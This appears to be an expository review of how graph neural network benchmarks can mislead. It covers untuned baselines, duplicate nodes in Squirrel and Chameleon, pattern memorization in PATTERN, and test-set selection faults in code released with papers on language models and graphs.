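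Results also depend heavily on how a dataset is prepared. Across the seven versions of DBLP, the GCN without types scored between 85.8 and 92.3, and RGCN's lead over it ranged from 2.1 to 8.0 points. Because seven of the 21 datasets are versions of DBLP, this one database gets a third of the weight in an average over all of them.

### Whether architecture has no effect

Yang and colleagues conclude from these results that "model architecture and complexity have no causal effect on performance". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that on these datasets a tuned RGCN does about as well as most of the more complicated networks. Other architectures can still do much worse. In the unified comparison on HGB, macro-F1 on Freebase ranges from 19.5 for DMGI to 48.2 for RGCN. If the models were tuned equally, architecture accounts for that gap of almost 29 points, and if they were not, the comparison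 cannot show whether architecture affects performance.

The formal causal analysis in the 2025 version, which uses potential outcomes and sensitivity checks, covers only relation types. The claim about architecture is based on the score tables, where a few of the newer models still lead.

For RGCN, too, the effects of data and architecture can't be cleanly separated. On a graph with only one relation type, RGCN is close to a GCN, but it uses a plain average in place of GCN's weights and a separate matrix for the node's own vector. Deleting the types from the data therefore has the same effect as deleting all but one of the neighbour matrices from the network. The 5.8 points measure how much the types help a network whose architecture has separate matrices for them.

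Suppose, for example, that a paper has two authors and eight terms as neighbours, and each neighbour carries one number. Both authors carry 1, which hints at the paper's topic, while the terms' numbers are uninformative and average 0. A network without types averages all ten and gets 0.2. RGCN averages each group separately, gets 1 and 0, and can learn to ignore the second. Now suppose each neighbour's vector also marks it as an author or a term. An attention network can use the mark to give the terms less weight, so explicit types add little. This would explain why Lv and colleagues found that edge types improved a GAT with separate input layers for each node type by at most half a point, while Yang and colleagues found that they improved an RGCN by several points. The value of the types depends on the architecture, which is hard to reconcile with architecture having no effect.

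The network also does not need a full matrix for each relation. *Enabling Homogeneous GNNs to Handle Heterogeneous Graphs via Relation Embedding* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives each edge type a single trained number that multiplies its edges, and each node type one for the node's link to itself. An ordinary GCN or GAT then processes the weighted graph. With vectors of length 64 on Freebase, which has 36 edge types and eight node types, this adds 44 weights to the 4,096 of a GCN layer. An RGCN layer without shared matrices has 151,552. In the example above, a large number for author links and a number near zero for term links would be enough.

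Wang and colleagues start all these numbers at 1, far above the usual size of a network's initial weights. They found that ordinary training then left them nearly equal, so they added a scaling factor that makes the numbers change faster. Without that factor, or with a badly chosen value for it, the same design could appear to gain nothing from relation types.

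## Checks on whether the benchmarks need a graph

The comparisons so far did not test the datasets themselves. If a tuned GCN and a graph transformer get the same score, the two designs may be equally good, or almost any reasonable model may get that score on that dataset. To find out which, researchers have stripped networks down to simple parts, searched the data for errors, and tested trained networks on newly generated graphs.

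### SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear steps

In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), Wu and colleagues deleted the ReLU function between GCN's layers. Without it, a GCN is a chain of matrix multiplications, and the weight matrices of all its layers merge into one. Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, write the resulting model, SGC, as

$$\hat{Y} = \text{softmax}(S^l X\, \Theta)$$

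Here $X$ holds the node features, $S$ holds GCN's fixed weights for each node and its neighbours, $l$ is the number of steps, and $\Theta$ is a single matrix of trained weights. The product $S^l X$ contains nothing to train, so a researcher computes it once and then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the result.

In the chain A–B–C from the GCN example, the weighted sums come from one step. A second step turns them into (0.75, 1.02), (1.02, 1.33) and (1.00, 1.02), and these three pairs are the regression's only inputs. On Cora, the regression has 10,031 trainable weights, compared with 23,040 for Kipf and Welling's GCN.

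SGC, which removes the nonlinearities between GCN's layers, scores about the same as GCN on the citation networks. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (Katsman, Lou and Gilbert, 2024) lists SGC at 81.7% on Cora, 71.3% on CiteSeer and 78.9% on PubMed, and GCN at 81.3%, 71.1% and 78.8%. The nonlinearities therefore gave no measurable gain on the three datasets that researchers used most to compare new kinds of layer.

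The more recent *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* extends the idea to more datasets. It summarises each node's neighbourhood with fixed functions, often only the mean, and trains an MLP on the summaries. With careful tuning, the MLP rivalled or beat the best graph neural networks and transformers on 12 of 14 datasets. The exceptions were Roman-Empire and Minesweeper, where the best networks are unusually deep. Computing the neighbourhood summaries in advance did not reduce accuracy on most of these datasets, although Rubio-Madrigal notes in slides on the work that people often assume it does. She also lists SGC as a forerunner. The models still use the edges, so the results show that message passing often doesn't need trained weights, but not whether the tasks need a graph at all.

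### Correct and Smooth

Huang and colleagues proposed a different simplification in 2020. Their method, Correct and Smooth, starts with a classifier that ignores the edges and brings them in afterwards through label propagation:

1. Train a simple classifier, such as a small MLP, on the node features alone. It gives every node a probability for each class.
2. For each training node, subtract the predicted probabilities from the true label. Spread these errors along the edges and add them, suitably scaled, to the predictions of the other nodes. This is the "correct" step.
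3. Replace the predictions for the training nodes with their true labels, and spread the result along the edges once more. This is the "smooth" step.

Both steps repeat the same update,

$$Z^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,Z^{(0)} + \alpha\, S Z^{(t)}$$

where $Z^{(0)}$ holds the errors in the first case and the corrected predictions in the second, and $\alpha$ controls how far the values travel. Suppose that there are two classes and that the classifier gives a labelled paper a probability of 0.6 for its true subject. The error is 0.4. If half of it reaches an unlabelled neighbour whose probability for that subject was 0.45, the neighbour's probability rises to 0.65 and its predicted class changes. The correction helps if a classifier that errs on one paper tends to err in the same direction on the papers linked to it.

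Katsman and colleagues describe Correct and Smooth as matching most of the leading models of its time with about a tenth as many weights, and researchers have since also used it as a baseline for language models. Part of its strength comes from passing the training labels themselves to nearby nodes at prediction time, whereas a GCN learns from those labels only through its weights. Beating GCN therefore doesn't show that GCN handles features and edges badly.

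The method is also not always a strong baseline. In *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe*, Xiong, Yeap and Ban (2026) reran it alongside seven other models on six datasets. It was never the best, and GraphSAGE came first on five.

### Edges as ordinary features

Logistic regression can use a graph without any spreading. Each node has a row in the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every neighbour and a 0 for every other node. LINK, a method from 2009, fits a logistic regression to these rows and ignores the node features. Delarue and colleagues append the node features to each row. In the chain A–B–C, node A's row is (0, 1, 0) and its features are (1, 0), so the regression's input is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). They report that this graph-aware logistic regression beats both early and recent graph neural networks on a varied set of graphs, and runs up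 to a hundred times faster than the best neural competitor.

The design needs many labels. On Cora, the average paper has four links, so the 140 training papers have about 560 links among them. At least 2,100 of the 2,708 adjacency entries are therefore zero for every training paper, and the regression can learn nothing from them. It also has a separate weight for every node, so it cannot learn anything about a node added after training.

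The appendix of Ritzert's study reproduces results from 2021 for several of these methods on Penn94, a network of Facebook friendships:

| Method | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGC, one step | features and edges | 66.8% |
| MLP | features | 73.6% |
| Label propagation, two steps | labels and edges | 74.1% |
| SGC, two steps | features and edges | 76.1% |
| Correct and Smooth, two steps | features, labels and edges | 78.4% |
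| LINK | edges | 80.8% |
| GCN | features and edges | 82.5% |
| LINKX | features and edges | 84.7% |

LINKX processes the adjacency rows and the features with separate MLPs and combines the results. On this friendship graph, GCN beat two-step SGC by 6.4 points, though they had tied on the citation networks. One-step SGC did worse than the MLP, so averaging a person's features with those of their friends removed useful information.

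### A tuned network that sees no edges

The simplest check is to remove the edges altogether and tune what is left. Katsman and colleagues did this for seven common node-classification datasets, and published a journal version in 2026. For six of the datasets, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | MLP, earlier score | MLP, tuned | GCN, copied from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
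| Amazon Photo | 69.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| PubMed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

Katsman and colleagues conclude that five of the seven datasets gain little from the graph, and that only Cora and CiteSeer clearly need it. The earlier MLP scores were plainly too low. The comparison with GCN is weaker, because only the MLP got a new hyperparameter search. They acknowledge this and explain that tuning every model would have taken too much computation.

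Their own follow-up experiment shows the effect. They tuned an MLP and a GCN on Amazon Computers, first with 100 of its 767 features and then with more. With 100 features, the GCN scored above 85% and the MLP was more than 30 points behind. With all 767, the GCN still led by just under 6 points, so the two no longer tied as they had in the table.

The network without edges probably scored 86.8% on PubMed partly because it trained on more labels than the usual split provides. That split has 60 labelled papers for training, and Luo and colleagues' thoroughly tuned GCN reached 81.1% with that many.

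*Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) gives a cleaner comparison because it tested networks with and without the graph in the same study. It reports that accuracy without the graph fell by about 14% on Cora and 7% on Amazon Computers, hardly changed on PubMed and Coauthor Physics, and rose on Coauthor CS. The two studies agree on PubMed and the two co-author graphs but disagree on Amazon Computers.

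Katsman and colleagues attribute the ties to features that "leak" the graph. On Amazon Computers the MLP caught up as they added features, while on Cora the gap stayed at 15 to 20 points. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that, on some datasets, the features and the edges provide much of the same information about the class. For example, a description can identify a product as a laptop without indicating which other products people bought with it.

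They also built a dataset of 1,000 nodes whose features are random and therefore useless. The task is to predict missing edges. A GCN's AUC was 0.547 and the MLP's 0.491, so the graph is necessary there, but the GCN barely beat guessing, so this dataset is not much of a test either. On three real social networks, GCN's AUC for link prediction was between 0.83 and 0.91 and the MLP's between 0.50 and 0.60. In Aiyappa and colleagues' work, however, multiplying the two nodes' degrees gave an average AUC of 0.83 with random negatives. If the social network tests also used random negatives, some of GCN's lead may come from degree alone.

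### Replacing the features or the edges

If an MLP ties with a GCN, that GCN gained nothing from the edges, though another network might. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, found that graph neural networks (GNNs) tend to overfit the graph they receive, using the edges even when they could in principle learn to ignore them and reach a better solution. An MLP can therefore outperform a GNN on a dataset where the edges carry some information, if the GNN also fits the noise in them.

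The small web benchmarks Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin may not need a graph. Each contains the pages of a university's computer science department, and the links often join pages of different classes. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an MLP matched or beat a graph network on all three. It also reports tests with random edges, with random noise in place of the features, and with the features shuffled among the nodes. On five other datasets, both the MLP and the graph network given noise for features did fairly well, so features and edges were each useful on their own.

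Xiong and colleagues built a classifier from parts such as the raw features, averages over neighbours, and differences between a node and its neighbours, then removed the parts one at a time. On Wisconsin, the raw features alone gave 88.6% and the full classifier gave 84.3%, but this result is uncertain because the full classifier's standard deviation was 4.2 points over ten splits. On Amazon Computers, the raw features gave 63.5% and the full classifier gave 78.7%.

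Ritzert compared the best score in the literature for an MLP, which does not use the graph, with the best other method in each paper. On Cornell, the MLP was ahead in 57.3% of papers. This comparison favours the MLP, because the best of many scores on a graph with 183 nodes is partly luck and the scores may come from different splits. Even so, the proportion is hard to reconcile with the idea that Cornell measures progress in using graphs.

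Whether a dataset needs its graph can also depend on the node features. In Roman-Empire, each node is a word. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) reports that a tuned MLP scored 44.3% with a custom set of features and 76.4% with vectors from the language model RoBERTa. A standard GCN with the dataset's original word vectors had scored 73.7%. If RoBERTa read each word within its sentence, its vectors already contained information about the neighbouring words, many of which are also neighbours in the graph. That would give the MLP much of the same information that a GCN gets from the edges.

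In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) propose a baseline for datasets of whole graphs. It uses graph invariants, which are numbers that depend only on a graph's structure. One is the Wiener index, the sum of the distances between all pairs of nodes, which is 4 for the chain A–B–C and 3 for a triangle. They train XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the invariants, the summed node features or both, so they can measure the contributions of structure and features separately.

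Across 26 datasets, these simple models were often competitive with message passing and transformers. Four invariants distinguished 292 of 400 difficult pairs of graphs, while the best of the graph neural networks listed distinguished 281. A graph neural network completed at most one tuning trial in the time the XGBoost baseline took for its whole search.

In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) turn such tests into a procedure for judging datasets. They perturb a dataset's features and edges, then recommend keeping, realigning or retiring it.

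### Duplicate pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

Two of the standard datasets for heterophily, Squirrel and Chameleon, had a worse fault, as many of their nodes appear to be duplicates. Each node is a Wikipedia article, the edges are links between articles, and the class is one of five levels of monthly traffic. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that many articles had identical traffic and the same neighbours. Squirrel, for example, contains a group of 48 nodes that all have traffic of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. Traffic ranges up to about 850,000, so a coincidence is practically impossible. Platonov and colleagues suspect that one node in each group is the real article and the others should not be in the data.

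Duplicates made up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. Because researchers split the nodes at random, copies of the same article ended up in both the training and test sets. If half the nodes are used for training, a test node from a group of 48 duplicates has a one in 2⁴⁷ chance of having no copy in the training set. A model can classify a duplicate by finding a training node with the same neighbours. GraphSAGE correctly classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% of its other nodes. On Squirrel the figures were 51.7% and 34.7%.

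Platonov and colleagues then removed the duplicates and reran 17 models. These are six of them, with accuracies in per cent and ranks before and after:

| Model | Squirrel | Squirrel rank | Chameleon | Chameleon rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 → 35.9 | 1 → 10 | 77.9 → 40.6 | 1 → 4 |
| GloGNN | 61.2 → 35.1 | 3 → 14 | 70.0 → 25.9 | 3 → 17 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 → 41.1 | 4 → 1 | 64.2 → 41.9 | 5 → 1 |
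| GCN | 39.1 → 39.5 | 6 → 2 | 50.2 → 40.9 | 10 → 3 |
| GraphSAGE | 35.8 → 36.1 | 9 → 9 | 50.2 → 37.8 | 9 → 13 |
| GAT | 32.2 → 35.6 | 14 → 11 | 45.0 → 39.2 | 16 → 9 |

FSGNN, GloGNN and FAGCN, which are designed for heterophilous graphs, led GCN by up to 30 points on Squirrel, mostly because of the duplicate nodes. The second-best model on both original datasets was a plain network without message passing that received each node's adjacency row as extra features. Duplicates have identical rows, so this input makes the leak especially easy to exploit.

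The smaller amount of training data cannot account for FSGNN's loss of 33 points on Squirrel. Removing more than half of the nodes left every model with less data to train on, but GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT did slightly better after the removal.

The new rankings also deserve little trust. On the filtered Chameleon, the top 13 models are within 4.2 points of each other, and most have standard deviations between 2.5 and 5 points. If a fifth of the remaining 890 nodes are used for testing, the standard error of a 40% accuracy is about 3.7 points. GCN's new third place is therefore no better evidence of its quality than its earlier tenth place was.

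The leak also distorts tests of whether the graph matters. On the original Chameleon, Xiong and colleagues' classifier scored 44.7% with raw features alone and 72.5% with all its inputs. On the filtered version, Platonov and colleagues' graph-free network scored 36.7%, and the best of all 17 models scored 41.9%. Most of the edges' apparent benefit on the original probably came from recognising copies.

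Many papers still use the flawed versions, and even researchers who know about the problem don't always handle it consistently. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) excludes both datasets from its main evaluation because of the duplicates, but trains on them and later tests on Chameleon.

### Five replacement datasets

Platonov and colleagues also criticised Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, which have 183 to 251 nodes each. One class in Texas has a single node, which cannot be in both the training and the test set. The researchers collected five larger datasets from different sources, with 10,000 to 50,000 nodes each. They required that edges seldom join nodes of the same class and that using the graph visibly improve predictions.

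The first requirement needs a careful measure. Edge homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, is high whenever one class is very common. Adjusted homophily corrects for this:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}{1 - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}$$

$D_k$ is the total number of edge ends at nodes of class $k$, and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The sum is the share of edges that would join nodes of the same class if links were random. Questions, one of the new datasets, links users of a question-and-answer site, and the task is to predict which users stay active. Its edge homophily is 0.84 because 97% of users stay active. Random linking would give almost the same value, so the adjusted homophily is only 0.02.

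The other four datasets are Roman-Empire, the Minesweeper grid, Amazon-Ratings (products that customers buy together, with their average rating as the class) and Tolokers (workers on a crowdsourcing platform, some of whom received a ban). To check the second requirement, Platonov and colleagues ran a graph-free network with residual connections. The scores are accuracies for the first two datasets and AUC times 100 for the rest:

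| Dataset | Graph-free network | GCN | Best standard network | Best heterophily design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 65.9 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 45.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| Minesweeper | 50.9 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| Tolokers | 73.0 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Questions | 70.3 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 78.9 |

Using the graph improves results on all five benchmarks. Standard graph neural networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places, and FSGNN, the strongest of the eight models designed for heterophily, took the other two. Platonov and colleagues call the recent progress on heterophily largely illusory.

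The comparison was not entirely even. Platonov and colleagues gave each standard network an MLP after every message-passing layer, residual connections and layer normalization, which they describe as important for strong results, but they did not give the special designs the same additions. The best standard networks also keep a node's own vector separate from those of its neighbours, as GraphSAGE does. Research on heterophily recommended this step, so that research was useful even though most of its complete architectures lost the comparison.

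*Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) reruns 11 models with tuned hyperparameters on separate groups of heterophilous datasets. It argues that only some of these datasets are truly difficult and that earlier evaluations relied too little on them. Two of the researchers behind the 2023 replacements have since helped build *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova), a larger collection of 14 datasets from industry. It criticizes many existing tasks for not testing whether the graph helps.

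### The 100 patterns in PATTERN

An MLP scores 50.5 on PATTERN, no better than guessing, so the graph is necessary. PATTERN is synthetic, has no accidental duplicates, and is one of the 14 datasets on which Luo and colleagues tested their improved classic networks. A program generates a random "host" graph, plants a smaller random graph (the pattern) in it, and joins the two with random edges. The model has to identify the pattern's nodes. The score averages the accuracy on pattern nodes and on host nodes, so the more numerous host nodes do not dominate.

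In *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi examine one detail of the program. It draws 100 patterns once and reuses them throughout. Each pattern occurs in 100 training graphs, 20 validation graphs and 20 test graphs, with a new host every time. To measure how much this reuse gives away, they wrote a lookup with no trained weights:

1. In every training graph, cut out the pattern, which the labels reveal, with its edges and node features.
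2. Convert it to a standard form that does not depend on the order of the nodes. This gives exactly 100 different forms.
3. Search each test graph for an exact copy of a known pattern with at least 14 nodes, starting with the largest. If there is none, take the largest copy of a smaller pattern.
4. Label the nodes of that copy as the pattern and all others as host.

The lookup scored 96.6 on the official test set, above every published model. It works because large patterns almost never arise by chance. A typical host contains about 0.00000002 accidental copies of a given 14-node pattern but about seven of a 10-node pattern, so most errors occur on small patterns. The lookup scored 50.6 on graphs with newly drawn patterns.

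They then trained five published networks on the official training graphs with their released settings and three or four seeds each, and tested them on new graphs. Some of these graphs contained the training patterns and others contained new ones. The last column gives the drop from familiar patterns to new patterns of the same sizes:

| Model | Official test | New patterns | Drop at equal sizes |
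|---|---|---|---|
| PPGT | 90.7 | 82.4 | 8.1 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 84.5 | 3.4 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| GatedGCN | 86.7 | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| Logistic regression on two-hop statistics | 86.6 | 86.3 | 0.0 |

The two networks that scored highest on the official test scored lowest on new patterns, while GatedGCN, the oldest of the five, went from last to first. Logistic regression on statistics of the edges up to two steps from each node scored higher than every training run of the five networks, but it beat GatedGCN by only 0.1 points, so those two are better described as tied.

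### Why the order reversed

A model can score highly on the official test by finding an unfamiliar pattern from its general properties or by recognising one of the 100 patterns from training, but only the first ability helps on new patterns.

A model can get quite far using general properties such as a node's number of neighbours, because pattern nodes link to all host nodes at the rate at which host nodes link within their own block. Suppose the host has five blocks of 20 nodes and the pattern has 20 nodes. Two host nodes are linked with probability 0.5 if they are in the same block and 0.35 if they are not, while a pattern node is linked to any other node with probability 0.5. A host node then has about 48 neighbours on average and a pattern node about 60, both with a standard deviation of about 5. Labelling nodes with more than 54 neighbours as pattern and the rest as host is correct for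 about 87% of nodes.

In the real data, logistic regression on a node's degree and the size of the graph scored 85.2. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also estimated that a predictor that knew all the program's probabilities but none of the patterns could score 86.8. Published scores up to 2023 exceed that figure by at most 0.4 points. For years, then, networks on this leaderboard could gain only a fraction of a point, because the detection problem was almost solved.

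Networks scored well above 86.8 by memorizing patterns. The more a network exceeded this reference on the official test, the more its score dropped on new patterns (a rank correlation of 0.9, though over only five networks). Networks that relied on memorization also fell below the reference on new patterns, presumably because a network tuned to familiar structures makes less use of the general signal.

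Three experiments with CKGConv suggest that the reuse itself is the cause. Leaving 20 of the 100 patterns out of training lowered the network's score by 3.3 to 5.1 points on test graphs that contained those patterns. Giving every training and validation graph a new pattern raised its score on new patterns by about 2 points, to the level of the reference, but removed its advantage on the official test. When trained on graphs that reused one of three new libraries of 100 patterns, the network beat the reference on its own library by 1.6 to 2.1 points but scored below it on the official test, whose patterns it had never seen.

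The CKGConv experiments also limit what the reversed ranking can show about architecture, because the same network ranked above or below the reference depending on its training graphs. The released settings were chosen on a validation set that reuses the training patterns, so they favour networks that memorise. GRASS and PPGT might do much better on new patterns after training on varied ones, but nobody has tested this.

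The benchmark's creators described the task as finding a fixed pattern in larger graphs, and the official test measures that. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi do not call the benchmark broken, but they object to reading the score as evidence that a network can detect structures it has not seen, or as a sign of general expressive power. They recommend reporting the same trained network's score on new patterns next to the official one.

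This changes how to interpret one result for the retuned classic networks. On PATTERN, Luo and colleagues' improved GatedGCN scored slightly below GRIT. But part of GRIT's score comes from familiar patterns, and in the new test GRIT scored 0.5 points below a GatedGCN without those improvements.

### Two kinds of tie

When two networks tie on a dataset, the designs may be equally good, or the dataset may be a poor test of the difference between them. Comparing the same designs on other datasets can help show which. SGC and GCN tied on Cora, but GCN led by 6.4 points on Penn94, so the nonlinear layers do matter on some graphs. Cora is still useful for comparing networks that use the edges with those that don't, since the MLP scores far lower there.

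The tie on Minesweeper is more informative. Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN scored 97.9 and the transformer Polynormer scored 97.5. A graph-free network scores about 51, so a high score depends heavily on using the edges well. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reached 99.86 without any training by computing the probability of a mine directly from the rules of the game and the visible counts. Since scores from about 51 to 99.86 are possible, two networks that both score near 98 are probably about equally good at this task.

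Luo and colleagues' results contain 13 near-ties between classic networks and transformers, and four of them are little help in judging whether attention improves on message passing. Two are on PubMed and Coauthor Physics, where a graph-free network does about as well as a graph network, and two are on Squirrel and Chameleon, where standard deviations reach 3.7 points. One of the classic networks' four clear wins is just as uninformative, because it was on Coauthor CS, where removing the graph did not lower accuracy in the 2022 comparison.

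## Tuned baselines against language models and graph foundation models

The networks in the earlier comparisons start from random weights and learn from a single dataset. Two newer kinds of method also use knowledge from outside that dataset. Some use a large language model to process the text attached to each node, such as a paper's abstract. Others, called graph foundation models, learn from many graphs in advance and then make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. In 2026, two studies, one for each kind of method, tested the reported gains against baselines with a fixed tuning budget. Methods using language models still clearly beat the baselines on about half of the tasks, and one type of graph foundation model beat tuned graph networks on every dataset.

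### Cheap baselines on the splits of three papers

Language models can help classify nodes by turning each node's text into a feature vector, by predicting a node's class from a written description of it and its neighbours, or by labelling extra nodes for a graph network to train on. All three uses need far more computation than a GCN. Podstawski asked how closely methods that need much less computation match them on the same splits and texts.

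The 24 tasks use splits from three sources. LLM4HeG (2025) is a method for heterophilous graphs, and KCoT (2026) was tested on the split from LLaGA, an older method. LLMNodeBed, the benchmark in *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?*, includes most of its datasets twice, once with few training labels and once with many.

Podstawski's four baselines start from the node texts. The simplest is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to words that occur in few other texts. The second adds averages of these features over neighbours up to three steps away. The third takes the first baseline's predictions and applies Correct and Smooth, which spreads known labels and errors along the edges. The fourth is an MLP that uses text embeddings from a pretrained encoder, e5-large-v2, and ignores the edges.

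Each baseline had 50 trials of TPE, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to propose the next settings, and validation accuracy alone decided between them. Podstawski compared the test score with the highest one that the original paper reports for any language-model method on the task:

| Baseline | Uses edges | Median gap to the language-model result | Within 3 points or better | Language model significantly higher | Baseline significantly higher |
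|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | no | 5.5 points | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| TF-IDF with neighbour averages | yes | 3.0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct and Smooth | yes | 2.3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Text encoder with MLP | no | 2.8 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

The significance tests cover only 22 tasks because they exclude KCoT, which reports neither a standard deviation nor a number of runs.

The medians hide large differences between datasets. In these examples, accuracies are in per cent:

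| Task | Best language-model result | TF-IDF | Correct and Smooth | Text encoder with MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52.3 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Texas | 89.1 | 83.2 | 80.9 | 88.6 |
| Cora, few labels | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 73.7 |
| Computer, few labels | 89.5 | 65.3 | 88.0 | 71.2 |
| Computer, many labels | 90.5 | 69.2 | 90.7 | 73.7 |
| Reddit, few labels | 70.1 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 60.3 |

On Amazon, logistic regression on word counts beat every language-model method in the original paper. On the Computer dataset, the edges matter more than the text encoder, and Correct and Smooth nearly matches the language models. The evidence for language models is strongest on Reddit, where they lead all the baselines by about 10 points with few labels and by almost as much with many. They also do better on PubMed, where Correct and Smooth trails them by 3.4 to 4.9 points on all three PubMed tasks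 (one from KCoT and two from LLMNodeBed).

### What the 12 significant gaps mean

The comparison is demanding for the baselines because it sets one fixed method against the best of several. Five different language-model methods, including a GCN with language-model vectors as its features, hold the top score on the 17 LLMNodeBed tasks. A researcher with a new dataset would have to choose among them without seeing the test labels. Using the best of the four baselines on each task would bring the baselines within 3 points on 19 tasks, with a median gap of 1.3 points, but it would repeat the same flaw in the baselines' favor. To avoid this, Podstawski named one baseline per family before the final analysis, though after seeing interim results.

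Some of the significant gaps come from only a few nodes. Texas has fewer than 200 web pages, and LLM4HeG tests on a fifth of them, about 37. Correct and Smooth trails there by 8.2 points, or three pages. This gap is significant in the test because both methods ran ten times on one fixed split, so the spread reflects only randomness in training. As with the three people in AIFB, a difference this small would not be significant in a paired comparison on the same nodes.

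The number of labels seems to matter too. The language-model result was significantly higher than Correct and Smooth on seven of eight LLMNodeBed tasks with few labels and on two of nine with many. Part of this contrast comes from noise. On Cora the gap is 2.3 points with few labels and 1.7 with many, but the many-label comparison uses a new split for each run, and its standard deviations are about four times as large. Still, the median gap also falls, from 2.5 to 1.6 points, which fits LLMNodeBed's finding that language models help most when labels are scarce.

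Podstawski did not rerun any of the language-model methods, so their published scores might rise with more tuning or fall under a cleaner procedure. The four baselines also do not include a tuned classic network, such as a deep GCN with normalization and residual connections, so it is unclear how much of the language models' lead one would remove.

### Faults in the released code

Podstawski also read the code released with several papers on language models and graphs, without running it. That code contains the faults described below, but it is often impossible to tell whether the same code produced the published tables.

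The most common fault was selection on test data. LLM4HeG's scripts choose the learning rate and weight decay with the highest average test accuracy over ten seeds. Another method's instructions are to report the best of several training rounds by test accuracy. To measure the effect, Podstawski applied LLM4HeG's selection rule to GraphSAGE, an MLP and FAGCN, a network for heterophilous graphs. Across 15 model-dataset pairs, the rule raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and by at most 0.9. A bias of this size would not explain most of the gaps in the table, although it might be larger for the full LLM4HeG method, which has more parts to select. The fault can also favour the baseline, as in one benchmark's script, which uses test accuracy to choose which version of the baseline GNN to keep.

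The GNN-as-Judge method trained on test labels. Its code retrains a graph network on test nodes for which the network and the language model predict the same class, using the nodes' true labels. The retrained network's predictions then become training targets for the language model. The code also scores the language model on 1,000 random test nodes but the graph network on all test nodes.

Copied baselines are a third problem. The KCoT paper has 32 baseline entries that match those in the earlier LLaGA paper, but it doesn't say so. On this split, scores for the same method can differ greatly between papers. LLaGA's accuracy on PubMed is 95.0% in its own paper and 90.3% in a 2026 paper on a rival method, RGLM. GraphGPT's is 94.2% in the KCoT paper and 81.8% in the RGLM paper. The RGLM code uses different node features, which may explain the discrepancy, but the choice of table still changes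 the GraphGPT baseline by about 12 points.

A data-loading fault in a 2026 study by Petkar and colleagues made text look useless on Cora. The study reported that models using only the papers' text reached 28.7% to 29.7% accuracy, and concluded that the graph structure alone is sufficient for this dataset. But its released loader takes the texts from one copy of Cora and the labels from another, and the two copies list the papers in different orders. The two label lists agree at 18.4% of positions, which is about what chance would give, since the squared shares of Cora's seven classes sum to 0.18.

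Podstawski rebuilt the loader and trained logistic regression on TF-IDF features. The model reached 80.9% with the correct labels but 29.1% with the mismatched ones, just below the 30.4% from always guessing the largest class. Experiments that remove the edges or the text to test whether a dataset needs them can therefore fail in the same ways as model comparisons. A score at the level of guessing is a reason to check the data first.

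### Industrial graphs with unfamiliar features

Language models always take words as input, but graph foundation models must handle graphs that differ in the number and meaning of their features and in their set of classes. One graph may describe each node by a user's age and region, and another by a road's length and speed limit. Early graph foundation models compressed all features to a common length, discarded them, or accepted only graphs whose nodes have text.

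Most tests of these models used citation networks, where the difficulty hardly arises. Bazhenov and colleagues built GraphLand partly for this reason. Its 14 datasets come from industrial applications, have at least 10,000 nodes each and mix numerical and categorical features. Each has two fixed random splits, with 10% and 50% of the nodes for training, and most also have a split by time, in which a model trains on older nodes and predicts newer ones. The baselines include gradient-boosted decision trees that receive averages of the neighbours' features as extra inputs, since companies often use such trees. These trees sometimes performed very well, and the foundation models then available were not competitive.

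### Prior-data fitted networks

A newer type of foundation model came from work on ordinary tables. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, learns to make predictions from a whole dataset at once:

1. Its developers write a program that generates random datasets. The distribution of these datasets is called the prior.
2. At each training step, the network receives a few new datasets. In each, some rows have labels (the context) and the others do not (the query).
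3. The network predicts the missing labels in one pass, and training adjusts its weights to improve those predictions.
4. After training on a very large number of such datasets, its weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real dataset, with its training rows as the context and its test rows as the query, and reads off the predictions.

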